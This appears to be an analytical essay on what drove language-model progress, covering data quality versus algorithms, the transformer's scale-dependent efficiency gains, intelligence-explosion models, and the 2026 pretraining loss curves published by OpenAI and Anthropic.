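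Other results show that the choice of data still matters well above $10^{19}$ FLOP. In *FLUX* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights needed $1.227\times10^{21}$ FLOP when trained on DCLM, an established corpus, but only $8.04\times10^{20}$ to reach the same score on a better-prepared one, a reduction by a factor of about 1.5. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports runs in which Nvidia trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens each, or roughly $5\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Their average score on ten tasks was 53.2 with one well-regarded corpus and 60.1 with another. That difference was larger than the gain from the architectural feature the paper introduced.

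The experiment's small scale could also have made data look less important. If Patel and Han used about 20 tokens per weight, as Chinchilla did, their largest runs needed only about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText could supply without repetition. Training Chinchilla on OpenWebText would have taken more than 150 passes through it. The small runs therefore mostly measure the benefit of the newer corpora's quality and capture little of the benefit of their size.

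The experiment left out reinforcement learning and didn't test whether synthetic data can extend a corpus. It also used public recipes and corpora, so it can't show what the leading companies gained from private ones.

### Contests that hold the data fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, comes close to isolating the effect of the learning algorithm. Contestants train a network of about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on a fixed collection of web text. They try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every record comes with its code and training curves, so anyone can see what changed.

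Architecture has contributed the largest share of the gains, although sorting the records is partly subjective because many of them change several things at once. The architectural changes are mostly adjustments to the transformer, such as extra connections between layers, and nobody has replaced it. Nearly all the time saved came from needing fewer operations. Faster software and better use of the chips gave a speedup of only about 1.1 times after 2024, partly because the starting program was already highly optimized.

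If the starting point represents GPT-2-style training in 2019, compute efficiency has improved about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold by 2026, much more than the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for recipes. Their last recipe, OLMo 2, doesn't use Muon, an optimizer from the contest. Contestants can also tune everything to one network size and one target, and some of their tricks probably won't work in larger models. The contest shows that there was still a lot to gain from better algorithms at this size, but not whether better data would have gained more, because the rules forbid changing the data.

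Byrnes roughly estimated the contributions of data and algorithms in a similar case. OpenAI spent about \$43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Karpathy's program nanochat later matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for \$73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering for particular hardware 2.5, and better data 8. Excluding cheaper hardware, data would account for 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale by these guesses, the largest share. Byrnes didn't measure the factors separately, so his breakdown is consistent with the total but unconfirmed.

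Subtracting the measured gains from algorithms from total progress doesn't show how much came from data, because the remainder can also come from algorithms nobody tested or from errors in the estimate of the total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found small gains from most of the individual algorithms it tested, and some readers credited data with the rest. Fogelson, a co-author, replied that the paper doesn't claim data must account for it.

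### Is a filter knowledge or an algorithm?

The split between data and algorithms in Patel and Han's experiment depends heavily on how one classifies the selection of data. If a better corpus counts as knowledge, knowledge supplied two-thirds of the gain. But much of the text in the newer corpora was already on the web in 2019, so if selecting it counts as part of the algorithm, nearly all the measured gain was algorithmic, apart from whatever came from text written since. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities is ambiguous in the same way.

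One test is whether the work adds information. Filtering adds none to the corpus because it only removes text, although the classifier may contain people's judgments about what is worth reading. Paying a doctor to write out a diagnosis adds information because the reasoning may never have been on the web. By this test, Patel and Han's result mostly supports the algorithm side, while the billions that companies spend on experts support the knowledge side.

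Rewriting training text is harder to classify as progress in data or in algorithms. *Physics of Language Models* describes experiments in which a model often couldn't answer a question about a fact after seeing it 100 times in the same words. The model could use the fact when the training text varied the wording, even though the rewritten text contained no new facts. A person can usually answer a question about something after reading it once, so rewriting seems to make up for a weakness in how the model learns. Filtering may do so too, since large models with enough compute seem to need it less. People who think a better learning algorithm is missing can therefore accept that data produced most of the measured gains, and argue that a better one would make much of the work on data unnecessary.

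How quickly an improvement can spread matters more for forecasting. Developers can run a good filter on all the text they already have, which might raise competence in many subjects at once. Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements to corpora look like ones automated researchers could find by testing one dataset after another. Patel and Han accept that progress in data might therefore speed up a lot if AI systems took over the research. Such systems could test thousands of filters on their own, but they would still have to wait for experts, such as doctors, to write down knowledge that isn't recorded anywhere else.

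## Whether a few insights did most of the work

The oldest model recipe in Patel and Han's experiment, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the experiment couldn't show how much the field gained by adopting transformers. The field may have gained more from that one step than from all the changes to the design since. The size of that step matters for Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute about whether progress comes in large or small pieces.

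### From the LSTM to the transformer

Before 2017, the leading network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and records what it has read in a fixed-length list of numbers called its state. Each new token changes the state, and learned gates control how much of the old content stays. The LSTM predicts the next token from the state alone.

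A name that appeared 500 tokens ago therefore has to survive 500 updates before it can help with a prediction. A computer also can't work out the state after the 500th token until it has the state after the 499th. This makes it hard to use graphics chips well, because they get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once.

The transformer instead uses attention, a way of looking up earlier text directly. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at this point, the key represents the kind of information a token has to offer, and the value is the information itself. The network compares the query $q_i$ of token $i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to that point, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average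 of the values $v_j$:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists, and $q_i\cdot k_j$ is larger when query $i$ and key $j$ match better. Suppose the network is processing "she" in "The nurse put the baby down because she was tired", and that only three earlier words matter. If the exponents are 4 for "nurse", 2 for "baby" and 0 for "down", the weights are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the output is mostly information about the nurse. The lookup would still take one step if "nurse" had appeared pages earlier.

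During training the whole text is already available, so a chip can process every position in a transformer layer at the same time. An LSTM needs 1,000 steps in sequence to process a text of 1,000 tokens, while a transformer with 24 layers needs only 24. But the transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

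Compute-efficiency gains capture only part of the transformer's advantage, because they count operations, and a calculation takes the same number of operations whether it runs in parallel or in sequence. They therefore understate how useful the transformer was to a company with thousands of chips.

### Many small gains and one that grows

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led by Hans Gundlach at MIT and first released in November 2025, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Gundlach's team took a transformer with 3.6 million weights, changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

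| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing (rescaling) numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalization formula | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

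The gains were even smaller in combination. The separate tests implied that reversing four of the changes that followed the original transformer would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but reversing them together reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Testing components one at a time exaggerated their value, perhaps because an old component works less well among modern parts than among the older ones it suited. At this small scale, everything the team tested, including the switch from the LSTM, accounted for a combined factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

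The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million weights, on web text. Epoch AI reports that in the first version of the study, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3\times10^{16}$. The later changes to the transformer hardly affected how fast it improved with scale.

The current version of the study gives fitted curves that show where the growing advantage comes from. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, the remaining loss falls as $C^{-0.093}$ for the transformer and as $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, so

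$$\text{gain}\propto C^{0.093/0.067-1}\approx C^{0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.5 times as large, so the seemingly small difference between the two exponents compounds over many orders of magnitude.

The only other change whose benefit depended on scale was the corrected ratio of model size to training data, which Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The old and new ratios perform about equally well at the scale of Kaplan's original experiments, but the new ratio's advantage grows at larger scales. Gundlach's team calculated this gain from the scaling formula instead of training models, and used the formula's original constants, not the corrected ones that Besiroglu and colleagues later published.

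At $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, the team's figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the extrapolated gains are 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from the corrected ratio and 2.6 from everything else, which multiply to about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total and the corrected ratio for 16 percent. The first version extrapolated further, to about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and got a total of over 20,000. According to the team's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the same two changes account for 91 percent of the gains at that scale.

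### How much rests on the extrapolation

Anyone can check the larger figure roughly from the two measured points. The gain rose from 6.3 to 26 while compute rose thirtyfold, which implies an exponent of

$$\frac{\ln(26/6.3)}{\ln 30}\approx0.42$$

Extending that trend to $10^{23}$ FLOP gives a gain of $6.3\times(10^{8})^{0.42}$, or about 14,000. The experiments measured only a 26-fold gain. The remaining factor of more than 500 comes from extrapolating to scales at which the team trained no LSTMs. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating", but still thinks the result adds quite a bit of weight to the case for scale-dependence.

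The estimated total gain is very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach's team made that gap 25 percent smaller or larger, while keeping the measured performance at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain at 2023 compute ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in each case.

The LSTM may also have been slightly handicapped, because the training program traced its errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could draw on 128. The team acknowledges that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling, since researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well. Kaplan's group found that the two designs improved at similar rates with size. If that also held for compute, the transformer's advantage would be the same at every scale. But experiments on speech models have found a steeper curve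 for transformers. There is strong evidence that the transformer was a large improvement, but it is much less certain whether it was worth a factor of 50 or 5,000 at the frontier.

Scale-dependence would explain why *Algorithmic progress in language models* credited the transformer with only about a fifth of the gains. That study gave the transformer a single fixed multiplier and assumed that everything else improved steadily over time. It acknowledged that this might understate the transformer's importance if the design made it easier to use more compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines a field that switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold in that time, the statistical method would show seven years of algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved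 an algorithm since the switch.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. According to Gundlach's team, the efficiency of modern mixture-of-experts transformers relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year as compute increases. It doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers if mixture of experts always doubles efficiency.

### How often new designs help

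Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer since 2017. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) retested more than 40 of them at Google, using a baseline of 223 million weights and the same training settings for all. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor adjustments, designs that had more weights or ran more slowly, or ideas first developed in the same software that Narang's team used. The last group suggests that some reported gains depend on details of the implementation. The team had asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who answered said the versions were correct.

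Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a model of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the baseline three times to measure how much its score varied by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two modifications were clearly better than the baseline and five were clearly worse. The best was Softpick, which gives tokens that match poorly an attention weight of exactly zero. It raised the average score on twelve benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.2 percent. The other modification that beat the baseline failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts.

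These experiments may underrate new designs, because a design may need its own settings and neither team tuned them for every candidate. A comparison at one or two sizes can also miss an improvement whose value grows with scale. Small improvements add up when people keep looking for them, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun. The tests show that a typical published idea helps little, but progress could still have come from either a few great insights or a long series of useful adjustments.

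The results of Zhao and colleagues also raise a problem for studies that measure efficiency by loss, as Gundlach's did. For changes to attention in particular, models with similar loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Sigmoid attention, which removes the requirement that the attention weights add up to 1, had a loss only 2.4 percent higher than the baseline's, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower.

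Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10. He attributes much of the other progress in language models to better data and to changes that can't sensibly be expressed as efficiency gains, such as training on human ratings or giving a model tools. Engineering for particular chips also matters, but its gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time.

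Byrnes treats the innovations that made long context windows practical separately. The original transformer keeps the keys and values of all the earlier text in memory, which becomes unmanageable for long documents. Multi-query attention, from 2019, saved memory by having the parallel attention units in a layer share one set of keys and values. This made the model somewhat worse, but later designs recovered most of the lost quality.

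*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) uses multi-query attention as an example of an idea that was of little use when it appeared. Its inventors tested it on small models that had memory to spare. Josephson's team found that it brought no gain in training efficiency, yet it became important as models grew. Byrnes similarly argues that researchers were slow to correct the ratio of model size to data because the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

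Josephson's team also combined three improvements that work at any scale and got about a 3.5-fold gain on a model with 165 million weights. They estimated from published results that the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models. Josephson estimates that advances needing a lot of compute made up perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain, and nearly all the advances of this kind that the team could find were the transformer and its derivatives. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a strong candidate for a later addition to the list of important ideas, but none of these pretraining studies covers it.

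### What this means for a sudden jump

Much of the interest in scale-dependence comes from the debate about a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve AI software, which increases their research capacity, so progress accelerates even though the number of chips hardly grows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued in 2025 that the first systems able to do all of AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months.

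A simple model shows what this requires. Let $R$ be all the research done so far, and suppose that software efficiency is proportional to $R^{r}$. If AI systems do the research, and twice the efficiency means twice the research per month, then

$$\frac{1}{R}\frac{dR}{dt}\propto R^{\,r-1}$$

When $r$ is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, but when it is below 1, each improvement makes the next one take longer. Researchers estimate $r$ by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs.

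If much of the past growth came from running the same few algorithms with more compute, this calculation overstates how much the research contributed. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman uses the first version of Gundlach's study to compare the 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 with the 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. With the smaller gain, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and an estimate of 1.5 for $r$ would fall to about 0.8, too low to sustain the explosion. Even the smaller gain comes almost entirely from the transformer. Tillman adds that the correction may be too small, because later studies suggest that the advantage of mixture of experts also grows with scale.

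Other corrections would raise $r$. Many estimates assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, but Ho's best guess is tenfold, which would roughly double $r$. Ho considers the net effect unclear but now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before. Tadepalli reached a similarly uncertain result in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which the research institute GovAI published in October 2026. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty.

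In November 2026 Davidson replied that scale-dependence counts against an explosion, but probably only slightly. The size of the correction depends on how AI companies measure progress, and Davidson guesses that they compare each new model with the previous year's algorithms, not with an LSTM. In an invented example, a company trains its 2025 model with $10^{25}$ FLOP and its 2026 model with $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To isolate the effect of research, it should test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale. If the old algorithms would need $2.5\times10^{25}$ FLOP to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

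The reply makes sense, since compute grows only a few-fold in a year. Even for an improvement as scale-dependent as the transformer, tripling the compute raises the gain by a factor of only about 1.5. But a small correction can matter when $r$ is close to 1. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5 is about a quarter less than one of 3.3, so the correction would lower an $r$ of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson wants companies to publish measurements to replace the invented numbers.

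Davidson's calculation also takes the 2026 algorithms as given, although researchers may have needed the larger runs of 2026 to discover them. Josephson and Tillman both stress this problem. An automated researcher limited to small experiments might reject an advance as important as the transformer because it looks no better than the existing method at that scale. Leading companies can probably avoid some of this problem by testing ideas at several sizes and extrapolating, and their "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. If the best ideas show no benefit below the largest scale a company can afford, its researchers won't find them by running more small experiments.

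Scale-dependence can also make a jump more likely if the discovery comes late. Gundlach's team estimates that the transformer gave about a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels, and that the gain grew over several years as companies built larger models. If nobody had found it until 2023, the first company to switch would have gained a factor of about 350 at once. A missing algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would arrive when enormous computers already exist. Tillman similarly points out that more compute may make some algorithms useful that are useless today, so there could be more to discover in an explosion that starts after compute has increased further.

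Tillman concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would slow progress more than people had thought, because fewer of the gains are available below the cap. Letting training runs grow while trying to suppress new algorithms would work less well, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. In 2026, for example, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin.

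A shortage of data could be another obstacle. Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026) argues that it would slow an explosion without stopping it. Better software gets the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment. When the essay appeared, Davidson still thought that scale-dependence could "very plausibly block" an explosion.

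Davidson sees two problems that could slow progress. Much of the recent improvement in data came from collecting what human experts know, and AI systems that surpass the experts would have to create better examples themselves. They would also lack textbooks and discussions about any new methods they invented, and current models learn a method well only after seeing many examples of its use. Each step might take 50 percent longer as a result. But if every step is lengthened by the same percentage, and each would otherwise have been shorter than the last, progress still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

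The assumption of an equal delay is doubtful if Patel and Han are right that data supplied most of the gains in pretraining. The forecasts extrapolate a rate of progress that people achieved partly by drawing on existing human knowledge, and creating new knowledge might get harder at each level. Davidson's answer depends on the explosion producing a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. AI systems could then learn most jobs from a modest amount of experience, such as recordings of 1,000 people at work for four months, or more than 300 years in total. Davidson expects such an algorithm to transfer well from computer tasks to other work. AlphaZero's learning procedure mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go.

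## What the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic show

Most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on published models, because the leading companies rarely disclose how their training is going. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of pretraining loss covering several years of its models. OpenAI's curve bends sharply downward in 2026, and people disagree about which input caused the bend.

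### OpenAI's curve

On November 22, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. These models have only been pretrained, and OpenAI tested them all on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Pachocki wants companies to track this loss because he thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a better compressor of data.

A good predictor can serve as a compressor because a file needs few bits to record a token that the model expected. OpenAI's chart gives the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is an average of natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking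 results in mathematics. A compression program would need about 1.43 bits per token with GPT-3.5 and 1.10 with the later model, so files compressed with the later model would be 23 percent smaller. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, fits a line with one bend to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's latest internal model. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, but nearly three years at the old one. How soon OpenAI reaches Pachocki's next range therefore depends on whether the new rate lasts.

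During the slow period, the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and then hardly moved. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, was little better than GPT-4 on this measure. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, about three and a half years, the loss fell by an average of 0.043 a year, which is twice the slow rate but little more than a quarter of the fast one.

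The total fall since GPT-4 isn't especially surprising either. Under the 2020 scaling law, in which loss is proportional to $C^{-0.050}$, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes

$$\left(\frac{0.91}{0.76}\right)^{1/0.050}\approx 37$$

times the compute. If algorithms and data together improve efficiency threefold a year, as older estimates suggest, they would supply a factor of 47 in three and a half years without any increase in actual compute. The comparison is crude, because the law describes web text and ignores the loss that no model can avoid, which would raise the figure of 37. But it suggests that the main thing to explain is why so much of the improvement came in 2026.

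### Why the loss began to fall faster

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's date for the bend. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and scaled up a few times in quick succession.

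gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It fits both the long plateau and the modest total fall. It also implies that the loss should soon fall more slowly, because OpenAI can use up a backlog only once.

A new learning algorithm could also have caused the bend. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, though that would be separate from the bend in the chart. In an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), he described new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling" and said that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. If he is right, it may be misleading to treat compute and algorithms as rival explanations, because a company that resumes large training runs also learns which ideas work at that size.

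Help from AI systems seems too small to explain most of the change. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made research engineering at the leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and later about 1.6 times as fast. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor$^{0.55}$ if compute stays fixed. In that model, working 1.6 times as fast raises the rate of progress by only 30 percent, far less than sevenfold. The estimate covers engineering, however, and AI systems could contribute more by suggesting ideas.

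Outsiders can't easily check this explanation. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even people who had seen the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

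Better data could have lowered the loss too, especially because OpenAI measures it on code. If the company put more code into its training mix, the models would predict code better even if they learned no more efficiently. Raschka expects some gains to come from this kind of "fairly boring work". Newer models may also have an advantage if the test code uses software libraries released after OpenAI trained GPT-4.

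Some of the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer turned the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. That could hide some improvement during the plateau, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026.

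The best evidence against the worry about code comes from other companies' models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web text and miscellaneous data written after the models' training cutoffs. Models that predicted one kind of text well generally predicted the others well, though individual datasets agreed less closely, so code looks like a reasonable test of prediction in general. This doesn't rule out that OpenAI shifted its own training mix toward code in 2026.

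The most useful additional data would be each model's training compute, which Raschka would also like to see. If the 2026 models fell on the same curve of loss against compute as the earlier ones, more compute would be enough to explain the improvement. If they fell below it, OpenAI could train models with old and new recipes on old and new data, as Patel and Han did with public recipes and data. It would have to do this at several scales to catch improvements that depend on scale.

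The dates of the improvements would help to distinguish a backlog of ideas, mostly from 2024 and 2025, from research sped up by AI, which should have produced many of its ideas in 2026. Measuring losses per byte instead of per token on several kinds of recent text would show how much of the bend comes from the tokenizer or the choice of code. Until OpenAI publishes some of this data, gw's explanation seems the most likely, mainly because it accounts for the plateau as well as the fall.

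### Anthropic's reply

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Loss falls over time at both companies. The slopes can be compared, but the levels can't, because each company uses its own test data.

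Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, so these models used less than five times its compute, though they came out about three years later.

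A fivefold increase in compute wouldn't explain much of the improvement since GPT-4. In the capability formula of Ho, Denain and colleagues, it adds $0.168\times\ln 5\approx0.27$, while better algorithms and data add 0.297 every year. The extra compute is worth about 11 months of those improvements. This comparison is rough because the figure of 0.168 is uncertain, but it supports Kaplan's statement. It also suggests that outsiders who overestimated Anthropic's compute underestimated its gains in efficiency.

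A lot of these gains may come from work on data, since Kaplan may use "algorithmic" in the same broad sense as most outside estimates. In that case, his statement is compatible with Patel and Han's finding. It is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic advanced mainly through larger training runs, but only weak evidence that better learning algorithms matter more than knowledge.

The limit of $10^{26}$ also applies only to training a model, not to all the research behind it. A company may run thousands of experiments to find an efficient recipe, or use a larger model to write training data for a smaller one, and the final model's operation count excludes that computation. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So Kaplan can credit algorithms and Pachocki can credit compute without necessarily disagreeing about how the companies made their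 progress.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection to a limit based on loss is that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives these figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's own index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
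| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

The gap also appears in Epoch AI's scores, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of index. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 128.8 and o3 147.1, a difference of 18 points. The best score among models without a reasoning stage rose by about 6 points a year, so the difference equals roughly three years of progress among those models. The effect continued in later models. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, yet Epoch AI scores them at 137.6 and 158.7.

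Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning, which trained the model to work through a problem in steps before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. The loss measures how well the base model predicts each token of existing text, not whether it can reach a correct answer after thinking for several minutes.

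Even an important improvement in prediction can be hard to see in the loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in a program are routine, such as brackets and repeated names. If one token in a thousand depends on understanding a difficult algorithm, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 10 to 90 percent in those cases, the average loss falls by only $\ln(9)/1000\approx0.002$. An improvement of that size could easily be invisible on OpenAI's chart, though it might determine whether the program works.

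Raschka says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model draw on it. If so, GPT-4o had much of the knowledge that o3 used but lacked a good way to use it, which supports the view that the training method was the limit at that point. People who think knowledge is the limit can reply that the later training also taught o3 new skills, which count as knowledge, and that the method would have achieved little without what the model had already learned from text.

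Ivanov estimated how much progress loss misses among models with downloadable weights. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and all had been trained to reason. He fitted

$$\text{score}\approx a-bL+6.9\,t$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, $t$ is the release date in years, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. At a fixed loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best scores for this kind of model rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have happened even if the loss had stayed the same. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models, or to a world with a limit on loss, where companies would put more effort into everything else.

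Kaplan expects a limit to have that effect, and thinks a shift toward reinforcement learning could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Companies could also change the measured loss through details of training or the test's format. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, but the model could otherwise be as capable as any other. Kaplan wants companies to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

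Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of its four measures of capability had accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in late 2024, even though OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. Companies had begun both to use more reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer before answering, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, didn't accelerate. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests progress there may have stayed steady because recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions.

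## How closely competence follows the training data

Epoch AI's explanation for the steady progress on WeirdML assumes that models improve mainly at what their training covers. Researchers can check this more directly by counting how often something appears in the training data and comparing the count with how well models handle it. If knowledge is the limit, the two should be closely related, whereas a learner as good as the one Byrnes imagines should need few examples of anything.

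### Images

In the best-known comparison of this kind, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 34 models that connect images with text. Ten of them were versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph by choosing the caption that fits it best from many options, even if it wasn't trained for that test. The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted the training examples in which each concept appeared in both the caption and the picture.

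Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of percentage points. These are the average accuracies for two network designs, of which ViT-L-14 is the larger:

| Examples of the concept | ViT-B-16, 12 million pairs | ViT-B-16, 400 million pairs | ViT-L-14, 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 16% | 52% | 60% |
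| 1–10 | 26% | 52% | 59% |
| 10–100 | 32% | 57% | 62% |
| 100–1,000 | 46% | 61% | 68% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57% | 71% | 77% |

With 12 million pairs, accuracy rises by about 10.5 points for each tenfold increase. Suppose that a rare snake appears in 30 of those pairs and the model recognizes it 32 percent of the time. If the trend continued, getting to 80 percent would take

$$30\times10^{(80-32)/10.5}\approx1.1\text{ million}$$

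examples. If the snake stayed equally rare, the whole collection would have to grow about 37,000-fold, to some 450 billion pairs.

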